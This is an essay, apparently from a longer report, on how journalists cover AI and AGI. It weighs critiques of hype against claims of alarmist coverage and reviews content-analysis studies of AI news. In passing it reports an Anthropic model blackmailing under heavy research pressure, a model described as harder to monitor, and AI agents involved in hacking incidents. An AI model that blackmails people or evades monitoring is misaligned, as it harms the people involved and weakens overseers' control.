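The AP Stylebook's entry on AGI advises reporters to consider who is making a claim of AGI and why, and to be wary of supposed breakthroughs. It tells them to use the abbreviation on second reference only when a direct quotation requires it, and to explain it there. Spelling out the term is inconvenient in a long article, but it keeps the abbreviation from making a disputed idea look like an established product.

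In an interview for the Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots*, Burke said reporters can investigate a company that will not cooperate by looking for government contracts, finding staff who have private misgivings about a tool they deployed, or running their own tests on the model. They do not need to be engineers or see all the code.

The guide by Schellmann, Kapoor and Sen covers an AI system from its training data to its effects on people. If a company advertises "95 percent accuracy", reporters should ask whether it tested the system on realistic cases or only on a held-back part of the original data. They should also ask what kinds of errors the system makes, because two tools with the same accuracy can make different ones. A cancer screening tool that raises false alarms sends people for unnecessary tests, but one that misses tumours may lead to deaths.

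An investigation in Rotterdam shows what reporting on present uses of AI can achieve. The city used a model to detect welfare fraud. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and Wired examined the model and its training data, and found that it often discriminated against women and people who did not speak Dutch. The model was little better than random guessing, and fraud investigators had raided the homes of innocent people.

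In an April 2025 Bloomberg column republished by the Taipei Times, Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of Wired and MIT Technology Review, suggested that people stop talking about AGI and keep asking "What does it actually do?" about each system. He showed that prominent forecasters meant different things by the term. Klein and Roose meant AI that could do almost any single cognitive task as well as a person, Amodei and Altman meant Nobel-level work, and Yann LeCun meant AI that could operate in the physical world. Readers can't see these differences in a headline that experts expect AGI soon. A reporter who follows Lichfield's advice would write that Amodei expects AI to do Nobel-level research within a couple of years, which readers could later check.

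Jonas Kaiser of Suffolk University and Lichfield both want reporters to say exactly which technology they mean, though their advice on wording seems to conflict. Kaiser's *"AI" discourse as misinformation* recommends "artificial general intelligence" or "generative AI" instead of plain "AI", because readers who see "AI" may think of film robots when the story is about a chatbot. The Reynolds Journalism Institute borrows the critic Jay Rosen's rule for election coverage, "Not the odds, but the stakes." It advises reporters to drop the language of a race between companies or countries, because it makes every new development look like progress and distracts readers from what is at stake.

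MIT Technology Review applied several of these ideas in *Hype Correction*, a package of articles about resetting expectations of AI. The package started from doubts that people had begun to voice in 2025 about whether AI was meaningfully improving life.

### How the advice has aged

The advice on how to check claims has held up much better than the critics' statements about what AI cannot do. It needs one correction, because a claim that makes money for a company can still be true. Drug companies profit when people believe their drugs work, and some of the drugs do work. The profit is a reason to look for independent evidence. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, points out that talk of powerful AI can be dismissed as a marketing ploy, and that scandals such as the one at the blood-testing company Theranos make the charge persuasive. Reporters can use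 that charge to avoid checking a claim, as they can by copying a press release.

The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* recommends reading new models' documentation as advertising for customers and investors. That is sensible for boasts about performance. But companies also publish unflattering information, such as OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the company would like. Reporters who dismiss everything a company publishes will miss these admissions.

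One of the checklist's examples shows that an unsupported claim can turn out to be right. In 2021 the New York Times wrote that chatbots were clumsy but would "eventually become truly conversational". Kapoor and Narayanan listed this as an unjustified claim about future progress, and the article indeed gave no evidence for it. ChatGPT came out two months after they published the list, and the forecast now looks largely correct. The newspaper should have given its reasons, but cutting the sentence would have left readers less prepared.

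Some critics also described AI's limits to reporters. Hanna and Bender said chatbots were good at one thing, predicting words from other words. AI Now wrote that AI cannot create and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made. Lichfield contrasted the best scientists, who challenge conventional wisdom, with language models, which look for the most likely consensus answer. These descriptions fit poorly with what AI can do in 2026. Agents now complete long software tasks, and in November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dated from 1859. The model could not have copied the proof, because nobody had written it before. It may be a remix of known mathematics, but only in the sense that most proofs by human mathematicians are too. "Predicting words" describes how a language model produces its output, not how good that output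 can be.

That September, Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had defended a similar position in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (Gebru and Bender, 2026). They argued that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked, and that the much-publicised hacking incidents were really failures of security. The Riemann proof came two months later and is much harder to play down. Earlier in the year, a reader commenting on *AI 170 Lack of Executive Order*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, had defended the press for ignoring AI mathematics, since companies would promote such results whether or not they mattered. But the reader thought it would be different if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis. AI has since passed that test, which was a fair one to set in advance.

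Gebru and Bender's objection to the phrase "runaway model", which they say shifts blame from a company to its product, has held up better. Reporters should name the company that built and ran the system, whatever the system can do. But the checklist also warns against describing AI as acting without human supervision, or as soon able to. That no longer works as a general rule, because agents now do long tasks with little supervision. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the May 2026 edition describes AI agents as systems designed to act autonomously and advises reporters to explain what a particular agent is for.

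Lichfield's other prediction was half right. He wrote in 2025 that a language model able to do almost any individual task would still be "as dumb as a brick" in an office. In Epoch AI's office tests, the leading models were far from useless but still fell short of an employee. Reporters can get answers like this if they keep asking Lichfield's question. AI Now's evidence on expert opinion also needs rechecking. It cited a survey from early 2025 in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. A reporter can still use the figure with its date, but not as a description of what researchers think now.

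Kapoor and Narayanan have since set out a broader view of AI, which still treats it as important. Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) summarises their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which places AI in the line of electricity, the car and the internet. Their checklist had warned against uncritical comparisons with electricity, so they evidently accept such a comparison when someone argues for it. They also caution people who agree with them too quickly. Interest in their essay surged after many users found GPT-5 disappointing, which they called strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They asked how reliable the evidence behind someone's view of AI's future could have been if one product can change it.

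## The case that coverage is too hostile and exaggerates danger

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, also thinks the press is too credulous about AI, but mainly towards people who predict catastrophe. She thinks reporters give these predictions more prominence than the evidence justifies. Technologists, investors and officials who favour fast development go further and say that pessimistic coverage turns the public against a useful technology. Gizmodo reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained on a podcast in January 2026 that respected people had "done a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative". "Doomer" is a hostile word for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity.

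The strongest form of this argument is that the news business and a few rich donors both favour frightening stories, so coverage would exaggerate the danger of AI however large it really is, and lawmakers would then act on the exaggeration.

Critics also complain that journalists dismiss AI without learning what it can do. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, grants that outlets such as the New York Times and NPR publish some smart assessments, but finds much of their coverage reflexively hostile. He cites a writer who listed ChatGPT's faults and admitted she had never used it. Hashim similarly complained about eye-rolling. A reporter who thinks AI is useless will probably miss its dangers as well as its benefits.

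### Bad news draws readers

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by Weiss-Blatt, gives three examples from 2023 of alarming AI stories that drew many readers. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that Kevin Roose's account of his disturbing conversation with the Bing chatbot was among the most-read stories in New York Times history. A Guardian journalist said that the paper's article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. An essay warning about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared.

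The Guardian example is the most useful because it compares a frightening article with a hopeful one in the same newspaper. All three examples suggest that editors have a commercial reason to prefer alarming stories, but a popular story can still be accurate, and Roose's conversation with the chatbot did take place.

Some of the evidence also comes from opinion pages. The Financial Times piece was an essay arguing for a slowdown. Weiss-Blatt's early attack on prestige newspapers, *The AI Doomers' Playbook* in Techdirt, cited "If we don't master AI, it will master us", a New York Times essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. Readers can fairly criticise a newspaper for publishing such essays, but the essays are poor evidence of how its reporters work.

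Even a balanced article may leave a frightening impression. A Fox News media column discussed an article in which Yoshua Bengio said he had trouble sleeping because he feared AI would design a lethal pathogen. The article also quoted Meta's AI chief, who expected a new era of prosperity. The columnist bet that readers would remember "the guy who can't sleep".

Weiss-Blatt asked AI journalists why the coverage was so negative, and some defended it. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told her there was "no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI". This is a good reason to investigate AI companies, which already employ people to publicise their successes, but a much weaker defence of printing unchecked predictions of extinction, since that holds nobody to account. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, said that AI produces more extreme feelings because its implications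 are more extreme, and that fears about the future grow out of harms people can already see.

### A funded movement supplies the alarm

Weiss-Blatt's most distinctive claim is that reporters quote warnings without explaining the two movements behind them. One is the rationality movement, which formed around the online forum LessWrong and tries to improve people's reasoning. The other is effective altruism, which tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. Many people belong to both, and many of them regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

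She traces much of the funding to a few donors, mainly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the early Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She estimates that such donors have spent more than $1 billion studying or reducing existential risk from AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and said its "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate.

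Some of the money does pay for publicity. This Week in Startups' *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarises an investigation by Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post, who found that ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation were working with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence. Weiss-Blatt also points out that the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. A reporter who describes the institute only as a non-profit leaves out its lobbying and funding, which readers would want to know about.

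Weiss-Blatt makes her strongest case for background checks in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a review of a documentary film about AI. The film presents Tristan Harris as standing between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, but his Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. She also says the film left out other interviewees' more extreme positions. Connor Leahy had called for a 20-year pause in AI development, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had written that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

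Funding explains why some warnings get more attention than others, but it cannot show whether a warning is true. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that wealthy people's agreement with a warning "isn't an argument against it". He also described the movement as fragmented, since Weiss-Blatt's own map of it includes hundreds of separate university laboratories, non-profits and blogs. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organisation, said AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks.

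Some estimates of the spending are doubtful. The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, reported that a network of donors around Moskovitz's organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, had spent $5.9 billion. The New York Post presented this as spending by "doomers". *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called that presentation deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds work unrelated to AI, such as global health programmes, so its total giving is a poor measure of spending on AI warnings.

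The critics of this money have interests of their own. Huang's fortune had grown by nearly $100 billion since the AI boom began, according to Gizmodo. By April 2026, Sacks had left the White House and launched a political fundraising group for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI, which complained to NBC News about who had paid one of the network's reporters, later bought the talk show TBPN. Weiss-Blatt's questions about who is speaking and who funds them are just as useful to ask about these critics.

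The donor network also doesn't explain all of the alarm. Bengio's warnings carry weight because of his scientific work. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the panic spread in September 2026 after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at two AI companies, helped set off the panic by resigning from Anthropic.

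Other media critics, like Kayser-Bril, blame the companies. Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, objected to a Politico headline that used "doomers" for the people who had opposed AI companies in the November midterm elections. He thinks the real doomers are AI developers who say their technology could end humanity but still demand control over it. The explanations partly overlap, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said the site's ideas heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. So a reporter cannot assume a warning from outside the companies is independent of them.

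### Coverage leaves out the benefits

Huang said that "90% of the messaging" about AI was pessimistic and discouraged investment that would make AI safer and more useful, as quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*. He gave no source for that figure, and companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI at the time. Weiss-Blatt cites a British analysis from early 2023 that did count headlines and found that only 13 per cent concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses. But Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies that found industry mostly led the coverage.

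Critics of AI companies sometimes also worry that AI's benefits get too little attention. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors argue that predictions of distant disaster distract the public from both AI's benefits and the harm it does now, according to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*.

As evidence of the effect on the public, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent of Americans. The poll does not show that American donors or journalists caused the difference, since China's government controls its press and the two countries differ in many other ways. Adelstein said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the donors promote. In early 2026 Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter, as listed in Reletter's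 *AI PANIC*, reported a study that found the public neither concerned nor mobilised by doomsday warnings. If the study was right, years of funded warnings had achieved little before the alarm in September.

Exaggerating present harms can also make AI look worse than it is. In the documentary, Karen Hao warned that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt replied that Hao had already needed to correct a key water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. Weiss-Blatt also cited drought-prone Maricopa County, Arizona, where data centres used about 905 million gallons of water in a year and golf courses used 29 billion. The golf comparison is helpful for the county as a whole, but it can't rule out a shortage in a particular town.

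### Fear leads to bad law

In May 2023 the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a technology policy group, asked lawmakers to pause new legislation aimed at generative AI "until the hysteria dissipates". The reasoning is that frightened legislators may ban useful technology or write rules for machines that do not exist. The proposals that worry Weiss-Blatt include government surveillance of computers, a ban on private commercial AI development and the shutdown of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks warned in January 2026 that pessimism could make America lose the AI race.

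The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal organisation, calls California's bill SB 1047 perhaps the best example of the donors' political influence. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Because it never became law, it is better evidence that fear can produce a bill than that fear produces bad law. People also disagree about whether it was a bad bill.

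A legislature that followed the Center for Data Innovation's advice to wait for calm might never act, even if the danger were real. In September 2026, more than three years after the center gave that advice, the public was more alarmed than before.

In the documentary, Leahy made the popular claim that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt answered that laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and much else already apply to AI. She is partly right, but no American agency had to approve GPT-6 Astra before its release. An accurate story would say that many laws cover what AI companies do, but few control which models they may release.

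Huang worries about careers as well as laws. In spring 2026 he said it would be "hurtful" if warnings discouraged graduates from going into software engineering and the country then needed more engineers, according to Fortune (2026). Warnings could have that effect, but students might also avoid the field because companies were hiring fewer junior programmers.

Weiss-Blatt also fears violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alert about a co-founder of the activist group Stop AI. He had said OpenAI was going to kill everyone on Earth, and the group said it had expelled him for assaulting another member. The case is a reason to report predictions of extinction carefully, but it does not show that news coverage influenced him. By Weiss-Blatt's account, Stop AI was a loose group of volunteers without the rich donors who fund much of the movement.

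### WIRED's coverage of the internet and of AI

WIRED has covered both the early internet and AI, so it is a natural place to look for evidence that the press has become more hostile to new technology. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, used an AI model to compare the magazine's coverage of the two. Mollick tests new models independently and takes no money from AI companies, according to *Ethan Mollick on AI* (Topol and Mollick, 2026). Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of WIRED, replied to the comparison. He was the magazine's executive editor in the 1990s, so Mollick was measuring the newer articles partly against Kelly's own work.

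An AI model can read decades of articles quickly and apply the same questions to each, so it is good at finding changes in tone, provided that people check a sample of its classifications. The result may depend on which articles it reads and how the question defines "negative". A model may also classify a calm report of a bad event as hostile. Publishing the list of articles and the instructions would let others repeat the test with a different model. But even a perfect measurement of tone would not show which period's coverage was more accurate.

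The media scholar David Karpf found a similar change when he spent a summer reading WIRED's entire back catalogue. He concluded that the magazine had become much more critical of Silicon Valley, but he also thought its writing and reporting had become much better.

The early coverage was probably too kind. In *Fight The Dour*, WIRED co-founder Rossetto (2018) recalled that critics had accused the magazine of blind optimism and that he had taken it as "a badge of honor". In 1994 the magazine ran an admiring feature about a think tank, the Global Business Network, without mentioning that the network had invested in WIRED. On its July 1997 cover, shown in Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?*, the magazine promised "25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world". Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, was surprised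 to find many of the old optimists still making predictions and insisting they had been right all along.

A former WIRED editor disagreed in a comment on Karpf's article. The editor said the magazine had mainly announced how important the technology was, without claiming to know where it would lead, and that even the stories the editor once cringed at had proved generally correct. The internet did change politics, business and culture about as much as WIRED expected, but the magazine was much less reliable at predicting whether the changes would be good.

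WIRED also does not represent the whole press of its time. A writer who commented on Karpf's article remembered that critical pieces were much harder to publish in the 1990s, even in mainstream outlets. But New York magazine announced in 1995 that "an Internet backlash is in full swing", according to a WIRED article quoted by Elon University.

### How to tell hostility from accurate bad news

Negative coverage of AI may reflect bad events rather than hostility. In the summer of 2026, AI agents were involved in serious hacking incidents that even Gebru and Bender regarded as real security failures. To show that coverage was too hostile, a researcher would need a record of events that did not come from the news.

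To test whether coverage is hostile, researchers could list a year's AI successes and failures from sources such as clinical trials, court records and incident reports, then ask experts to rate each for importance and strength of evidence without seeing the coverage. If newspapers regularly ignored successes but reported equally important failures, that would be good evidence of hostility. If they covered both about equally, the negative tone would probably come from the events themselves.

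Counting mistakes is another way to test whether coverage exaggerates danger. Weiss-Blatt says the documentary let an interviewee claim that an Anthropic model had learned to blackmail "on its own", when researchers had strongly pressured the model and tried hundreds of prompts. One film that she chose to criticize cannot show a pattern. Her complaint would be justified if a random sample of stories exaggerated danger much more often than benefits. The sample would also have to include stories that understated danger, since her review covered only exaggerations of it.

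## What studies of AI coverage and its readers have found

Researchers were studying the content of AI news long before the alarm of September 2026, though they have mostly measured tone and topic and have seldom counted errors. Their findings can still help test part of each complaint. If newspapers repeat company marketing, their articles should rely heavily on company sources and favourable claims. If reporters dismiss AGI, they should rarely mention it, or mention it mainly to mock it. If the press is hostile, it should publish more bad news about AI than good and mention human extinction often.

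### How a content analysis works

In a content analysis, researchers code a sample of news articles by fixed rules and count what the articles contain. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), two journalists and a journalism teacher, studied how Danish media had covered AI in Danish companies in 2025. They published enough of their working to show each step.

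The researchers searched a news archive for articles that mentioned AI near the top and contained a business word and a Danish place term. They dropped 14 articles behind a paywall and read the remaining 1,189. Of these, 498 were relevant, 83 were duplicates and 608 were about something else, so a count based on the search alone would have been more than double the number of relevant articles.

The coding scheme sets out what each coder records. The Danish team judged tone from the headline and subheading. An article was positive if these presented AI mainly as an opportunity or solution, negative if mainly as a problem or risk, and neutral otherwise.

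The team then checked whether different people applied the rules in the same way. In a first trial, all three coders separately rated the same ten articles on a five-step scale from strongly positive to strongly negative. They all chose the same tone for only 25 per cent of the articles. They cut the scale to three steps, and agreement improved in a second trial. But it reused the ten articles, which they had already discussed, so it was a weak test of how the new rules would work on articles they hadn't seen.

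Simple agreement can also mislead, because coders sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two coders each label 80 per cent of headlines positive and 20 per cent negative, entirely at random. They will agree on 68 per cent of headlines without reading any of them. Many researchers therefore report Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If those two coders read the headlines and disagreed on 16 per cent of them, alpha would be 1 − 16/32, or 0.5, even though they agreed 84 per cent of the time. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want about 0.8.

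Coders can agree on how to apply a rule even when the rule is doubtful. The Danish study gives "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry" as an example of a negative headline, but the headline implies that builders are losing money by not using robots, which is nearly an advertisement for robots. Of the 27 articles about companies that used little or no AI, 78 per cent counted as negative. These made up about a fifth of the study's negative articles, and some may have criticised companies for using too little AI.

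### Whether coverage is favourable

Older research mostly supports the critics who call AI coverage promotional. Rasmus Nielsen reviewed it in 2024 for the Reuters Institute. In a British study from 2018, nearly 60 per cent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. People from industry made up 33 per cent of the sources, almost twice the share from universities. A Canadian team found that the country's newspapers treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted very few critics. Nielsen also cited a review of 30 studies, most of which had found largely positive coverage. Most of this work predates the boom in generative AI systems such as ChatGPT.

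*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found more cautious coverage in 208 articles published by the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 points, and agreement between them (alpha) was generally above 0.8. Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. The most common complaint, found in 53 per cent of articles, was that AI did not work well enough.

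Few articles used hype language, which Vicsek and colleagues defined as very positive or grandiose expectations. More articles expressed disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier promises, but most did neither. One example of disappointment is a New York Times article on the failed ambitions of IBM's Watson system.

The tone depended heavily on the newspaper and on whom the reporter quoted. In the table, an "invested" source is anyone with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including a university researcher helping to build it.

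| Articles | Number | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| Quoting only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quoting invested and other sources | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quoting no invested source | 41 | 12% | 71% |

These figures suggest that a reporter who speaks only to a product's makers will usually write a favourable article. They don't prove that quoting another source would have changed the article, because its subject also affects its tone. A reporter covering a product launch naturally calls the company and one covering a wrongful arrest calls a lawyer, but the two stories would differ in tone whoever the reporters quoted. Reporters can also supply criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only invested sources, 38 per cent of those in the New York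 Times focused mainly on drawbacks, compared with 7 per cent of those in the Wall Street Journal.

The pattern matters for AGI because AGI stories are largely about the future. Articles that quoted only invested sources were almost four times as likely to predict improvement as articles that quoted none. Articles that dealt only with the present were more often about drawbacks than benefits.

Cautious coverage can still be inaccurate. Some of the articles expressing disappointment forecast slow, modest progress, but ChatGPT appeared five months after the sample ended. These articles may have described the products of 2021 correctly while preparing readers poorly for 2023.

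The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study in which João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that included the arrival of ChatGPT. They found fascination with the technology but not simple hype. Journalists at all three papers tended to treat AI's arrival as unavoidable and its consequences as uncertain, and they also compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change.

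Magalhães thinks this habit served "the interests of Big Tech" because it left little room for people who want to resist the technology. How much room they deserve is partly a political question. But he found something that counting positive and negative articles would miss, since a reporter can write a frightening story about AI and still imply that nobody could stop it.

The Danish study covers a more recent year and a subject more likely to get favourable coverage. Of its 498 articles, 47 per cent were positive, 32 per cent neutral and 21 per cent negative. Trade publications were the most favourable of the larger groups, with 54 per cent positive and 11 per cent negative. National news media were far more evenly split, with 38 per cent positive and 34 per cent negative. A Danish industry foundation funded the programme that Vestergaard and colleagues worked on, and two of them came from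 news organisations in the sample. They published their full dataset, so others can recode the articles to check for leniency.

The broadest recent figures come from CARMA, a company that sells media monitoring and advice to public relations departments. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of 12,000 articles from leading outlets in 2025 were positive. Chief executives made up 43 per cent of the most prominent commentators, which is consistent with earlier findings of industry-led news. In *Perceptions of AI*, also for CARMA, Sanchis (2026) coded another 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. Positive coverage had fallen to 47 per cent, and negative coverage had risen from 13 to 28 per cent.

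Some of that change may come from the sample, since CARMA covered 37 national markets in 2025 and 45 in 2026. The firm also has a commercial reason to notice a worsening mood. Its 2026 report advises clients to prepare their chief executives for AI's "reputational challenges", and CARMA sells that kind of help. An academic team should repeat the count before anyone relies on the exact figures.

Even so, a fall of this size fits the complaint that the press is becoming more hostile, though it could equally reflect worse events in those six months. Sanchis links much of the negative coverage to cybercrime, lawsuits and the use of AI in war. The figures do not support Jensen Huang's statement in January 2026 that 90 per cent of the messaging about AI was pessimistic. He may have meant more than the news, but CARMA rated only 13 per cent of the previous year's articles as negative.

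### How often the news reports existential risk

The largest count so far suggests that human extinction took up a small part of AI news, at least until late 2024, but critics of frightening coverage and critics of company marketing both think reporters give the subject too much space.

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported harm and summarise each harm. It found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, with high agreement (alpha of 0.97), and GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

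Existential risk came fifth of the six categories they ranked. These are the shares of the 16,312 articles that mentioned each one:

- societal risks, such as job losses and political deception: 50.6 per cent
- legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy: 32.9 per cent
- cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI: 14.2 per cent
- content safety risks, such as sexual images made without consent: 8.3 per cent
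- existential risks, including loss of control over AI: 7.2 per cent
- environmental risks: 1.9 per cent

About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, under 3 per cent of all the AI articles collected. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent), and outlets in Europe and the Middle East mentioned it more often than those in other regions.

The ranking is less exact than the percentages make it look. The researchers started with 12 categories and kept only the six in which the model found at least 70 per cent of the cases that human coders had found. They judged about 15 per cent of its labels on the hand-coded sample plainly wrong. Their software also could not read most of the articles it located, often because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge for access are probably under-represented. But existential risk would have to be more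 than four times as common as they measured to match the second-largest category.

In a second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same three researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa that reported harm. They used a different set of categories, the seven groups of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o scored 0.90 with these groups, against 0.60 on the longer list. The score combines how many cases it found and how many of its labels were right, and 1 is perfect.

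In the American articles, socioeconomic and environmental harms ranked first at 37.3 per cent, followed by malicious use at 31.1 per cent. Existential risk was not ranked separately because it falls under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", a group that appeared in 20 per cent of the articles. That group also includes chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so 20 per cent is far higher than the share of articles about extinction.

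Both papers draw on the same news database and the same months, so they should not count as two independent findings. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a smaller study of that year's American coverage, gives a similar impression. It lists existential risk as one of five recurring fears, along with disinformation, job losses, biased algorithms and environmental damage. All three studies end long before September 2026, when extinction led the evening news on two American networks. Researchers have not yet measured how much coverage it has received since.

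### Why the results differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether AI coverage is favourable, but much of the disagreement comes from what each team chose to count.

The choice of outlets has the most effect on how positive coverage appears. The Wall Street Journal supplied almost half of the articles in the study of American dailies and was easily the most favourable to AI of the three papers. If each paper had equal weight, benefits would dominate in about 42 per cent of articles and costs in 40 per cent. The Danish figures would look less positive with fewer trade publications.

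The number of AI articles in the three American dailies peaked in 2019, dipped, and then shot up in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT. Vicsek and her co-authors studied a year in the dip, when reporters had few impressive new products to describe, so a study of 2019 or 2023 might have found more excitement in the same newspapers.

A study's results can depend on which AI topics it includes, even within one outlet. CARMA found that 69 per cent of coverage of AI investment in 2025 was positive, well above its figure for AI as a whole. In Denmark, 72 per cent of articles about efficiency and profits were positive, but articles about regulation tended to be negative. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) studied only coverage of generative AI in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, and found that societal and economic impacts were the most frequent subjects. A study of all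 kinds of AI in the same two papers would have a different sample.

Most of these teams gave each article one overall tone, but hype belongs to particular claims, so an article rated as cautious can still contain it. Where Vicsek and her co-authors found hype language, it was often in one or two sentences connected with people from industry. Such an article may count as balanced even though it repeats a company's grandest promise unchallenged. The critics who compiled the checklist of eighteen pitfalls looked at individual sentences, so they could find fault with articles that would count as balanced by overall tone. Counting whole articles can also exaggerate how much coverage a topic gets. In the 27-country study, an article with one line about extinction counted the same as an article about nothing else.

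Sorting articles into categories can also hide differences in whom they describe as victims. In the six-country study, right-leaning American outlets reported discrimination by AI more often than left-leaning ones did. Much of this coverage concerned bias against conservatives, or an image generator that portrayed America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial-recognition match.

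Some researchers are trying to make the results of studies of AI coverage easier to compare. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker analyzed the debate about AI in the news both manually and with automated methods, which helps separate real differences in coverage from differences in method. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) proposes four standard categories for such studies, including how new a technology seems and how writers judge it.

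### How little of this research is about AGI

Almost none of these figures describe coverage of AGI. The Danish scheme had no category for AGI. CARMA tracked 16 common storylines, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI bubble", but none about AI reaching human ability. *Method, Mind, and Morality* used software to find the main topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, but it too examined how people understand AI in general.

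Coverage of AGI is hard to isolate partly because of how reporters use the term "AI". Kaiser complains that journalists write "AI" for both AGI and generative AI. A researcher who searches an archive for "AI" then gets articles about both, along with articles about factory robots and fraud detection, and often cannot separate them without reading every one.

The study of American dailies provides the most direct evidence. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" were almost absent from its 208 articles, and writers who used them usually criticised them as unrealistic or as a source of hype. Only five articles were entirely about the future. This is good evidence for Hashim's complaint that journalists did not take AGI seriously, at least for that year and those newspapers. But he published the complaint two and a half years after the sample ended, when AGI was a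 far more common subject.

The British study *What to expect when you're expecting robots* argues that news outlets shape expectations of AI through the sources they choose and the comparisons they offer. It calls the result "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", which Nielsen's review describes as a collection of separate technologies that together seem able to solve almost any problem. Readers could therefore come away expecting something like AGI from articles that never used the term.

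To test the three views properly, researchers would need to sample articles that mention AGI, superintelligence or human-level AI and code each claim separately. For a forecast, they could record who made it, whether it came with a date and a definition, and whether anyone without a stake in it had replied. Until then, figures about AI news in general are only a rough guide to AGI news.

### Effects on readers

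A count of articles cannot show what readers believe after reading them. In *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future* (2026), its announcement of the study of American dailies, Corvinus University of Budapest wrote that optimistic or pessimistic framing strongly influences what people expect of AI. That may be true, but the study coded newspapers and did not question any readers.

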